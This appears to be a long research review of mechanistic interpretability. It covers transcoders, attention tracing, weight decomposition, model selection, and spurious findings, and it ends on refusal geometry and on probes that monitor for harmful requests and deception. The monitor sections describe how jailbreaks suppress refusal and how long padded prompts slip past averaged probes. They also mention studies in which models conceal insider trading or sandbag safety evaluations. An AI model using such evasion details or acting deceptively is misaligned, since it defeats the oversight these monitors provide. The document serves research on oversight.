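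They also found that transcoders can "shatter" the geometry of a representation. Studies that started from the geometry found that models represent numbers on a helix and add them by rotation, while attribution graphs show a collection of lookup features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. This is partly because a CLT feature adds a contribution from each number and fires if the total passes a threshold. If it fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because those pairs use the same four contributions. No single feature can therefore pick out exactly the pairs that add up to 5 directly from the two numbers, so the CLT has to use intermediate lookup features. MLP neurons have the same constraint, so the lookup features may be real, but a graph of them doesn't show that they are parts of a regular shape.

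### What the interventions confirm

Because the graph describes a simplified model, Ameisen and colleagues treat it as a set of hypotheses to test on the original model. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured how much later features changed. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.72, which is good evidence that the graphs include many of the right connections.

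The simplified model predicted the effects of an intervention much better in nearby layers than in distant ones. The team made the same change to the original model and the simplified one, then compared the effects at each later layer. One layer on, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Over further layers, their directions diverged and the predicted sizes could be far off. Larger CLTs reconstructed activations more accurately but predicted direction slightly worse and size clearly worse, so using more compute on the same training objective doesn't fix this.

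Some tests are also guaranteed to confirm the graph. The interventions hold MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so any direct effect within that range has to agree with the graph. They also keep attention frozen, so they can't reveal what the graph misses by freezing it. The informative tests measure indirect effects and changes in the model's final answer, such as the switch from Austin to Sacramento. Even in these tests, the researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their original strength to change an answer, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

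Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as a biased sample that shows certain mechanisms exist but not how common they are. A method with that success rate is useful for generating hypotheses but would be a poor basis for ruling out a dangerous mechanism.

### When the penalty rewards skipping a step

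A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has features that can write to later layers, so it can merge a chain of features that only keep a concept active, but it can also skip a real intermediate step. In 2026, researchers demonstrated this problem on a two-layer network whose weights they set by hand. The network takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second checks whether both are true.

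A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table, in which four features detected the four inputs for which the answer is true and wrote the answer directly to the second layer's output. Per-layer transcoders, which can't write to later layers, recovered both steps.

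The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut. In Anthropic's version, each active feature adds

λ × tanh(c × ‖d‖ × a)

to the loss, where a is its strength, c is a constant, and d is all the vectors it writes, joined end to end. Suppose each of those vectors has length 1. Two features that write to one layer each have a combined length of 2, while one feature that writes to both layers has a length of √2, or about 1.41. For 16 layers, the comparison is 16 against 4. The tanh function never exceeds 1, so a very active feature adds at most λ however many layers it writes to. Both versions may rebuild the activations equally well, and the loss then favours the one with fewer steps.

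Showing that this happens in language models is harder, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, a CLT had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the two methods led to different explanations of how the model recites "sell" in a list of verbs from the MIT software licence. The per-layer transcoders had general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Weakening these features changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model could not have memorised. The CLT had no such features, and its features suggested pure memorisation. The effect of weakening the list features supports the per-layer transcoders' explanation, but the researchers concede that the CLT could be right about this prompt and that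 the per-layer transcoders could have introduced steps the model doesn't take.

One commenter asked whether the skipped step matters, since a one-layer network could compute the same function. The researchers answered that a CLT is meant to show how this particular network computes it. Another commenter asked for inputs on which the shortcut gives wrong predictions, such as values between −1 and 1, and argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to such errors. This would be a good test and is easy to run on the toy network. A third had tried penalising each layer's vector separately in CLTs for Qwen 3, which removes the √2 discount, and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. That is informal evidence that the discount is not the main cause of the imbalance in real models.

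Ameisen and colleagues had already described a similar case. Their per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, while the CLT didn't show this interaction. Letting each feature write to only five layers might help. In an 80-layer model, this would cut the number of separate decoders from 3,240 to 390, so the more faithful method might also take less compute. But a CLT could still skip steps within those five layers, and the researchers who proposed the limit had not yet tested it.

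### Tracing attention

Anthropic's team addressed the frozen attention weights four months after the original paper. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that a head computes for a pair of tokens before softmax. If each activation is a sum of feature directions, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

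score = Σ_i Σ_j f_i × g_j × (u_i · W v_j)

Each f is the strength of a feature on the attending token, and each u is that feature's direction. The g's and v's are the strengths and directions of the features on the token it attends to, and W is a matrix belonging to the head. The full version also includes bias and error terms. With 100 active features on each token, a single head has 10,000 terms for one pair of tokens, so the researchers sort them and examine the largest.

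Researchers also need to know which heads carry each edge. If two features are five layers apart and each layer has 12 heads, then at each layer a path can go through any head or bypass attention, which gives 13⁵, or 371,293, possible paths. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. This is practical because SAEs at every layer can take well under 1% of training compute. But without transcoders, the effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear, and the attributions may hold only for the exact prompt.

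The method explained several cases that the earlier graphs could not. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the team stopped these heads from matching the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", Haiku predicted other aunts' names. On the multiple-choice question, the heads attend to features that mark an answer as correct. Because of error nodes, the team still could not fully trace how the model identified 1945 as correct.

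Kamath and colleagues expected Haiku to answer whether bananas are yellow by recalling the colour of a banana and comparing it with the one in the question. They instead found some attention heads that attend to "banana" when the colour fits and others that attend to it when it doesn't. When they changed "yellow" to "red", the features on "banana" gave little indication of why the answer changed. The clearest difference was in which heads carried the information, and a graph with frozen attention leaves that out.

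The scores explain why a token attracts attention, but softmax makes its share depend on the other tokens' scores too, and the method cannot automatically explain why those tokens received less. Other researchers are trying to explain attention without SAEs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* looks directly for the small subspaces in which the features of the query and key tokens have to match, and finds interpretable ones in large language models.

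Open tools now cover larger models but mostly keep attention frozen. Hanna and colleagues extended open-source circuit tracing from models of 2 billion parameters to 14 billion, partly by keeping the transcoders' decoders on disk and loading them only when needed. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) used transcoders on four models between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. On the smallest, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's 98.7% of the time. The paper concludes from this that poor transcoders don't explain why it found no circuits for one task. The high match rate does make that explanation less likely, but the hand-built XOR network shows that a replacement can match every output and still miss a step in the computation.

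### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids a replacement model by dividing the network's own weights into parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) argues that training writes a network's mechanisms into its parameters, so researchers should look for them there. In its method, each part is a vector with one entry for every parameter in the network, so storing ten thousand parts of a 67-million-parameter model would take 670 billion numbers.

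Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, called this method impractical because it takes too much computation and is sensitive to settings. They switched to much smaller parts, each reading one direction and writing one direction within a single weight matrix. The parts still add up to the original matrix, and several can work together on a representation with more than one dimension. But each part on its own still handles only single directions, because larger parts take more memory to store.

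*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, VPD, which divides the matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 parts. The model uses only about 10,000 of them at all, and an average token needs 205. During training, removing any combination of the parts a token doesn't need must leave the model's output nearly the same, even when an algorithm picks the combination to change the output the most. VPD thus trains for the kind of faithfulness that circuit tracing can only check afterwards.

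The method also applies to attention without freezing anything. The parts often span several heads, and pairs of parts determine where the model attends. One pair detects the word "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Bushnaq and colleagues also used their understanding of the parts to edit the weights by hand and change how the model predicts emotions.

With only the parts that VPD marks as necessary for each token, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 8% to 12% of its training. In a search for damaging removals, the average divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps but 25 after 160, so some parts that VPD marks as unnecessary can still matter a great deal in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete robustness to such removals is necessarily desirable, and how much is enough remains an open question. VPD balanced accuracy against the number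 of active parts better than transcoders did, but this advantage disappeared when all the methods were trained on the same objective.

Training limits VPD more than storage does. Storing the parts takes 60 to 150 million numbers, two to five times as many as the weights they describe, which is a much lower ratio than for the Gemma 2 9B CLT. But VPD measures the effect of every removal on the model's final output, so each training step runs the whole model several times, including repeated forward and backward passes to find the most damaging combination of removals. A transcoder can instead be trained on stored activations. The largest language model that Bushnaq and colleagues have fully decomposed is about 1/200 the size of the largest that open circuit-tracing tools can handle.

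## Which models, layers and behaviours get studied

Compute can influence which model a researcher studies, where in the model they look and which behaviour they try to explain. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet instead of its MLP layers, and gave lower compute as one reason. A standard transformer's MLP has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and the compute for training an SAE is proportional to the width of the activations. If Sonnet follows this pattern, the compute for 34 million features on the residual stream would have been enough for only about 8 million on an MLP layer, using the same amount of text.

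They chose the middle of the model, where they expected to find abstract features. Compute does not explain this choice, because an SAE takes the same compute to train at any depth and collecting activations takes less at early layers.

Later papers often study the layers for which others have already released SAEs. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), which proposes a new type of SAE, used existing SAEs as teachers. It therefore studied layer 6 of 12 in GPT-2 small, layer 8 of 12 in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, and layer 12 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. Its Gemma SAEs had 4,096 features because the release it drew on included only that size.

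### Counts of the models studied

The broadest count comes from *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), which started from the 411 works cited in a survey of interpretability and kept the 184 that dated from 2019 or later and ran experiments on open transformer models. For each paper, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives about 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%, although much better open models were available by then. In 2019 and 2020, the median open model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied, and in 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

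These figures overstate the field's ambition by recording only the largest model in each paper, and understate it by excluding closed models, which leaves out Anthropic's work on its own systems. Some older models had no MMLU score, so the team estimated one from models of similar size. The count also ends in 2024, and small models have improved a great deal since.

*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviews research on how language models represent syntax. BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words, accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. The review attributes this mostly to BERT's early availability, strong performance and suitability for many research questions. About two-thirds of the studies looked only at models trained on a single language, nearly always English. An abstract in the INTERPLAY Workshop's *Accepted Papers* similarly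 says that knowledge of how language models encode linguistic information is rooted in studies of BERT and GPT-2.

In a quick count of the first 19 papers listed in the *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2025), only four abstracts name a model. Two name Gemma 2, and none names GPT-2 or Pythia. This sample from one workshop is too small to show which models dominate interpretability research, and the other 15 papers may use any of these models.

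### How a model becomes standard

GPT-2 small, released in 2019, is still in regular use. *Model Selection Guide*, an online tutorial, recommends it for SAE research because trained SAEs already exist, and for quick prototyping because it runs on an ordinary processor. The tutorial suggests Pythia models with 410 million or 1 billion parameters for "serious research". Pythia's developers released checkpoints from throughout training.

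Software libraries also influence which models get studied. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated an earlier study of GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B and extended it to Llama 3.1 8B. All three models were already supported by TransformerLens, a library that gives researchers access to activations. The original code was public, but it was spread over several branches, and many scripts needed significant changes. Researchers who pick a model the library doesn't support have even more code to adapt.

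Compute alone doesn't explain why researchers prefer models with released SAEs. Training one SAE with 131,072 features on Gemma 2 9B, including computing the activations, takes about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. That is around 110 hours on an H100 at half its peak speed, or $325 at $3 per hour. Many groups could afford this, but they would have nothing to compare the SAE with. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) matched its new SAEs to released ones by layer, dictionary size and sparsity, and left out a baseline at some layers of Gemma 2 2B because the collections it used had no matching SAE. Researchers could train the baseline themselves, but readers might suspect it was a poor one.

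A new release can also draw researchers to larger models. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used standard public models, SAEs and labels to audit the tools that practitioners rely on. It could cover every layer of Gemma 3 27B, a model more than 200 times the size of GPT-2 small, because Gemma Scope 2 covers them all.

Researchers may use a small model because its circuits are already known, even when they have the hardware for a larger one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran its experiments on H100s, each of which could hold a model dozens of times larger than GPT-2 small. But it used GPT-2 small for three tasks, including the two-name task from *Interpretability in the Wild*, and a four-layer model for a fourth. The study compares circuits that algorithms find with reference circuits from earlier work, so it could only use models that already had a reference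 circuit.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) is a study that small models made possible. It also uses the two-name task, in GPT-2 small and in five models of the same size that researchers at Stanford trained from different random seeds. No large commercial model has five public copies that differ only in their random seed. In each of the six models, the paper considers a pool of 14 attention heads, which has only 16,384 possible subsets. That is few enough to test every one and find the smallest circuit for certain, so the paper could run thousands of audits of claims about circuit size and check whether each verdict was right.

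The choice of model also limits which behaviours can be studied. Mueller and colleagues point out that a mechanistic analysis means little unless the model performs the task well. GPT-2 small can complete the sentence about John and Mary, but it can't follow complicated instructions, carry out a long plan or knowingly mislead a user. Researchers therefore can't use it to learn how models do these things, however good their methods are.

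### Access to large models

Memory is often a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. At the usual 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes. GPT-2 small needs a quarter of a gigabyte, which fits on any laptop. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes, which takes two 80-gigabyte chips, and Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 gigabytes, which takes at least eleven. Running a 100-token prompt through the 405B model takes 8 × 10¹³ FLOPs, or about a sixth of a second of computing time on one chip. But at $3 per chip per hour, keeping the model loaded costs $33 an hour, and the researcher would spend most of that time reading results and writing code.

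Many researchers can share this cost by using the same loaded model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) for this purpose. A researcher writes an experiment on their own computer with a library called NNsight, which converts it into a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF. NDIF performs those operations while running the model and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. In one example, setting three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to a high value makes the model complete "The truth is the" with the opposite of its usual answer. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described the system, users took turns on a loaded model, and running several experiments in the same forward pass was planned but not yet possible.

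NDIF helps with some methods more than others. A patching experiment suits a remote service well because it returns only a few numbers. Training an SAE requires billions of activations, which is far too much data to send back to a user.

A shared service also can't help with models whose weights are secret. Commercial interfaces return text, but not the activations or gradients that probes, SAEs and patching need. Only the developer can run these methods on such a model, so outsiders have to rely on what the developer publishes. For example, Anthropic displayed its results for Claude 3 Sonnet with a simplified tokenizer. Outside researchers can repeat the method on an open model, as several groups have done with circuit tracing, but they can't check a particular claim about Claude or try prompts that Anthropic did not choose.

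### The charge of toy problems

In 2023, an interpretability researcher published a series of posts criticising how researchers concerned with AI safety chose their problems. The critic wrote that papers rarely included a reason for the choice of task, and that none of the tasks seemed especially relevant to safety. If researchers try several tasks and report only the one that gives a tidy result, readers can't tell how often the method fails.

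The critic also argued that the tasks were misleadingly easy. A person can write a short program that picks the right name in a sentence about John and Mary, which makes it easy to guess what the network might be doing. But people train neural networks for problems they can't write programs for, and the most important failures are unlikely to have such simple explanations. Much of this work also required many hours of expert labour per circuit, which would not scale to large models.

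The critic also worried that selected examples steer a field towards methods that work well in the best case, when safety depends on the average or the worst case. Some early work on image models used computer-generated pictures to show what a neuron responds to. The pictures in a well-known paper were clear, but typical ones were much harder to interpret. When other researchers tested how well people could predict a neuron's responses, real images helped more than generated ones.

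One commenter replied that many toy problems in science had led to theories that later solved real problems, and that understanding small mechanisms in depth could prove useful in ways that are hard to predict. The critic agreed that toy problems had often been useful, but thought they should eventually lead to tools that can compete with other engineering methods, and saw no clear trend in that direction after six years. Another commenter thought the critic's call for automation asked for too much, and that it would be enough if the human labour required grew much more slowly than the network.

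The critic accepted exploratory work but objected to it making up most of the field's effort, and praised *Interpretability in the Wild* for its tests. The critic also proposed two challenges, in which researchers would have to recover the rules that a small image classifier and a one-layer transformer had learned. Both are still toy problems, but the researchers don't choose the task, which removes the selection problem without requiring a large model.

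Some of this criticism is out of date. Researchers have since used circuit tracing to explain how a commercial model refuses requests and invents answers, neither of which is a toy behaviour. The complaint about selected examples has held up better, because the published circuits still come from the minority of prompts on which the method worked.

In *The Case for Model Science*, Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026) offer a different defence of narrow work. They point out that neuroscientists learned a great deal from single patients. Over fifty years of research on H.M., a man with severe memory loss, revealed the role of the hippocampus in forming memories. Averaging over many patients with different injuries would have obscured this role. In their view, researchers can use single cases to form hypotheses about how a system works, then use group studies to test whether those hypotheses are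 general.

This is a good argument for studying one model in depth, but a weaker one for choosing GPT-2 small. Biecek and colleagues complain that researchers lose interest in a model once a stronger one appears, even while millions of people still use it. They want more study of deployed systems. H.M.'s case was informative partly because human brains share much of their anatomy. Researchers would need to test whether GPT-2 small is similarly related to a current model.

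### Whether findings carry over to larger models

Some findings from small networks recur in large ones, though the form can differ. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers in 2015 and 2016 found single neurons in recurrent networks that tracked properties such as line length. Claude 3.5 Haiku also tracks line length, but represents it along a curve in six dimensions.

A better-known case is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Biecek and colleagues write that the induction heads found in GPT-2 remain relevant to understanding GPT-4. That is plausible, because all large language models can continue a repeated sequence, but GPT-4's weights are secret, so nobody outside OpenAI can check.

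In 2023, Lieberum and others tested the standard circuit methods on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. According to Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, the methods worked on this larger model, but the researchers could only partly explain what the components they found were doing.

Venkatesh compared three sizes of Pythia with three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on three tasks: the two-name task, continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. For each task, Venkatesh switched off attention heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to cut the model's performance by 80%.

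| Model | Two names | Repeated sequence | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | Cannot do the task | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Within each family, the counts don't rise steadily with model size, which is evidence against the common belief that circuits always become more spread out in larger models. The counts differ much more between families, which Venkatesh attributes to grouped-query attention, used in Qwen 2.5 but not in Pythia. In this memory-saving design, several heads share the same keys and values. Most leading models now use it or something similar, so they might be easier to study than results from GPT-2 small suggest.

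The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The two families also differ in training data, training recipe and, for the facts task, prompt format. Six or seven heads share each set of keys and values in these Qwen models, so one removal may disable several heads. For the smallest Qwen model on the facts task, the paper lists the number of removals as one in its table but eight in its text. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both names and facts was in the first layer. Removing a random head from a middle layer did no harm, so not every head matters this much. But the models might need a first-layer head to process any text, in which case its importance would reveal little about how they handle names or facts. Measuring how much its removal harms performance on unrelated text would settle this and take almost no compute.

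*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) also finds that grouped-query attention matters, but in the opposite direction. In models without it, changing a single head flipped at most 43% to 63% of answers, depending on the model, compared with 20% in models with it. By this measure, single heads matter less in the newer design. The two papers used different tasks and measures, so both could be right, but together they give little reason to expect a circuit from GPT-2 small to look the same in a current model.

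The same paper compared the internal representations of different models using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The score averaged 0.875 in the layers before a model settles on its answer and 0.274 in the layers after. The paper predicts that findings about how models process input will transfer between models, but that findings about reasoning in late layers mostly won't. This prediction is based on similarity, not on tests of particular circuits, and the paper found that features the models share do not always affect their answers.

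*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) tested transfer more directly, by using a circuit from a small model to predict the matching circuit in a larger one. On six tasks, the predicted circuits often reproduced the larger model's behaviour, sometimes better than circuits found by attribution on the larger model itself. This suggests that small models can provide a cleaner signal. Transfer worked less well for Qwen 2.5 and for larger gaps in size. It worked best from Llama 3 1B to 3B, a threefold difference that is small compared with the gap between GPT-2 small and a frontier model.

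Findings seem to depend less on the particular training run. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that models trained from different random seeds reached the same developmental milestones at very consistent times, and that the milestones were also highly correlated between different models. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* got similar overall results on Gemma 3 at 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and on Llama 3.1 8B.

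Researchers therefore have to test separately whether each finding transfers to other models. Mueller and colleagues included GPT-2 small in their benchmark because it has been studied so heavily, but warned that it may use qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models trained on more data. Checking whether a larger model has a known circuit usually takes far less work than finding a circuit there from scratch, because the researcher already knows what to look for.

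### Findings that may not be real

Before asking whether a finding transfers, researchers should ask whether it is true of the model they studied. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The scanner measured so many places that some appeared to respond by chance, and the analyses hadn't corrected for this.

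Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem and a deeper one. They replaced all the weights of a BERT model with random numbers and ran 300 IMDb film reviews through it. Several of the main directions in its activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. The network had learned nothing, but the probe could still succeed because random layers pass on a scrambled version of the words they receive, and words like "terrible" predict a bad review.

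The more places a researcher looks, the more likely they are to find something by chance. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads were involved in a behaviour, and a researcher tested each at the usual 5% significance level, about seven would still appear to be involved. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is over 99.9%. Dividing the threshold by 144 corrects for testing every head, but the divisor also needs to include the other layers, tasks and models the researcher tried and didn't report.

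Méloux and colleagues think the deeper problem is that several explanations often fit a network's activations equally well, and several mechanisms can each be enough to produce the same behaviour. Exhaustive searches of toy models have found incompatible explanations of a single behaviour, all of which passed the usual tests. A researcher who finds one of them may have no reason to look further. Which one they find then depends on details such as the dataset or the algorithm's settings, and explanations that make the same predictions on the tested inputs may make different ones on new inputs.

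Researchers found the incompatible explanations by searching small models exhaustively. A large model may have just as many, but nobody can list them. A single clean circuit in a large model is therefore weaker evidence than the same circuit in a model small enough to search completely.

Méloux and colleagues propose comparing every finding with what the same method produces on a randomised copy of the network. For probes, this comparison removed some false findings and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. They call it a very low bar, since a finding can pass this test and still be one of several equally good explanations. They would prefer researchers to test each explanation against serious rival hypotheses and report how uncertain it is.

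The compute needed for even this minimal check depends on the method. A probe requires running a few thousand texts through the network a second time. An SAE trained on the real network won't fit the activations of a random one, so the comparison requires training another SAE, which doubles the compute. For a collection as large as Gemma Scope, checking a sample of layers would probably be enough.

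## Whether safety-relevant nonlinear structure is under-studied

If language models store weekdays on a circle and linear methods describe the circle badly, nobody is in danger. The bias matters for safety if it hides something about deception, refusal or hidden goals. That charge combines three claims, which researchers can test separately:

- Networks represent some safety-relevant properties nonlinearly.
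- Linear methods miss this structure when they have the same data as nonlinear ones.
- Missing it leads someone to misjudge whether a model is safe.

Each claim can be true without the next. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents line length along a curve, but a linear probe predicted the length almost perfectly. A nonlinear monitor might beat a linear one by a point without changing any decision.

### The geometry of refusal

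Researchers have studied the geometry of refusal more closely than that of any other safety-relevant behaviour. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, Arditi and colleagues, working in English, traced refusal to a single direction in 2024. Later work has complicated this finding.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They found cones. A cone with perpendicular basis vectors b₁ and b₂ contains every direction of the form

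λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ are zero or positive.

For example, the cone contains the direction b₁ + b₂ but not b₁ − b₂. All the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although directions in the larger cones controlled refusal less reliably. Within the Qwen family, bigger models supported cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their activations also have more dimensions.

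A five-dimensional cone is a counterexample to the claim that one direction controls refusal, but it is not curved. It lies in an ordinary five-dimensional subspace, where five dot products give an activation's position. Interactions between directions are better evidence of nonlinearity. Wollschläger and colleagues found that a change along one refusal direction altered how strongly later layers expressed another, even when the two were perpendicular. The layers in between are nonlinear and can mix the two. The team then searched for directions that do not affect each other in this way, and found several.

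A search of this kind can find directions that influence a model's output but that the model does not normally use. As a partial check, Wollschläger and colleagues showed that changes to the input text can also shift activations along one of the independent directions. They note that the directions may not capture fully distinct mechanisms, because they optimised every direction towards the same target responses.

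*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also found several refusal directions, one for each of the 11 categories of refusal it compared, such as refusing for safety reasons and refusing because the model lacks an ability. Related categories had similar directions. But steering along any of the directions led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. An analysis with SAEs suggested that this is because the categories share a core of refusal features, while additional features shape the style of each refusal.

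Recognising harm also seems to be separate from refusing. In the multilingual model that *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined, the direction for harmfulness was nearly perpendicular to the change in activations that accompanies a refusal, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 at every layer. The harm signal peaked in the middle layers and the refusal signal in late layers. *Minionese* describes a similar 2025 result by Zhao and colleagues, who also found that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safeguards) stops it from refusing. A monitor that reads only the refusal direction would miss such a request, but a second linear probe for harmfulness could catch it.

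None of this work has found a safety-relevant property stored on a curve or in a magnitude code. None of the counterexamples to linearity in the survey by Lee and colleagues concerns such a property either, and the survey lists deception, sycophancy, honesty and refusal among its linear representations.

That pattern is weak evidence that safety-relevant properties are linear. Researchers found circular representations of days and months partly because it is easy to guess that a calendar might form a circle, whereas nobody knows what shape to expect for deception. The severity of a harm and a model's confidence in a false statement both vary continuously, so they are natural places to look for curved ones.

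### Monitors for harmful requests

Researchers have compared linear and nonlinear methods most directly on harmful prompts, where labels are plentiful. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extended the linear probe with products of activation values. For an activation z, their score starts as

score = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ + Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + …

and continues up to products of five values. The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. The third can detect pairs of values that matter only in combination, such as the product of "mine" and the move number that gives a disc's colour in Othello. The full polynomial has about 250 times as many parameters as the linear probe, but that is still tiny next to a language model.

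The team trained every probe on WildGuardMix, which has 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them written to evade safeguards. The table gives F1 scores on the test prompts. F1 is high only if a probe flags most of the harmful prompts and most of the prompts it flags are harmful.

| Probe | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 3 30B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.0 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 83.2 |
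| MLP | 88.5 | 85.5 | 87.9 | 83.8 |
| Polynomial | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 | 84.5 |

The polynomial probe beat the linear probe on all four models, by 0.04 to 1.35 points. Some of these gains could be noise, since an accuracy of 88% on 1,700 prompts has a sampling error of about 0.8 points, though using the same prompts for every probe makes the comparison more precise than that. The gains were larger for particular categories of harm, up to 10% on some models.

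Changing the data affected scores far more than the choice of probe did. The linear probes scored 10 to 12 points lower on the test prompts than on held-out prompts from the training set, and the nonlinear probes dropped by about as much. Oldfield and colleagues did not test small training sets, where they expect nonlinear probes to need more protection against overfitting. Most safety-relevant properties have far fewer labeled examples than harmful prompts do.

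Google DeepMind has tested probes under conditions closer to real use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on several other kinds, including prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens in which harmless code surrounded a harmful request. The overall error in the table combines nine tests and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

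| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| MLP with attention over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| MLP with attention over short windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

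The linear probe in the top row fails badly because it averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose 900 harmful tokens score 5 each and the other 899,100 score −1. The average is −0.994, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. A linear probe that used the highest moving average of its scores caught nearly all the long attacks but raised many false alarms. The MLP with attention over all tokens missed most of these attacks despite being nonlinear. The way a probe combines tokens therefore explains most of the difference on long prompts. The experiment doesn't show how much the nonlinearity helped, because no linear probe used the attention windows that worked best.

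The linear baseline may also have been weaker than it needed to be. On a set of public classification tasks, Kramár and colleagues got a median AUROC of 0.814 from their own linear probe, while an earlier study had reached 0.944 with logistic regression, which is also linear. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team attributes the gap to training settings that it had tuned for much larger probes. Its best nonlinear probes reached 0.975. Better training of a linear probe thus raised AUROC about four times as much as switching from a good linear probe to the best nonlinear one. The nonlinear advantage was much larger on one dataset about everyday moral judgements (0.94 against 0.83), but there too the better probe could give some tokens more weight than others.

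Compute did influence the design. Training on long prompts would have cost 22 times as much, so the team looked for probes that could generalise from short ones. When the team did train on long prompts, the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks fell from 88% to 1.3%. Longer training prompts fixed a failure that someone could easily have blamed on the form of the representation.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built on SAE features did worse than plain linear probes at detecting harmful intent. This is evidence against using SAEs as monitors, but not evidence of nonlinear structure, because a linear probe on the original activations succeeded. The information was available along a direction, and the SAE had lost part of it or spread it over many features.

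### Probes for deception

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research carried out the best-known test of linear probes for deception, using Llama 3.3 70B. The test included cases in which a model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) report that logistic regression distinguished deceptive responses from unrelated text better than their other methods, including a difference of averages and probes on SAE features.

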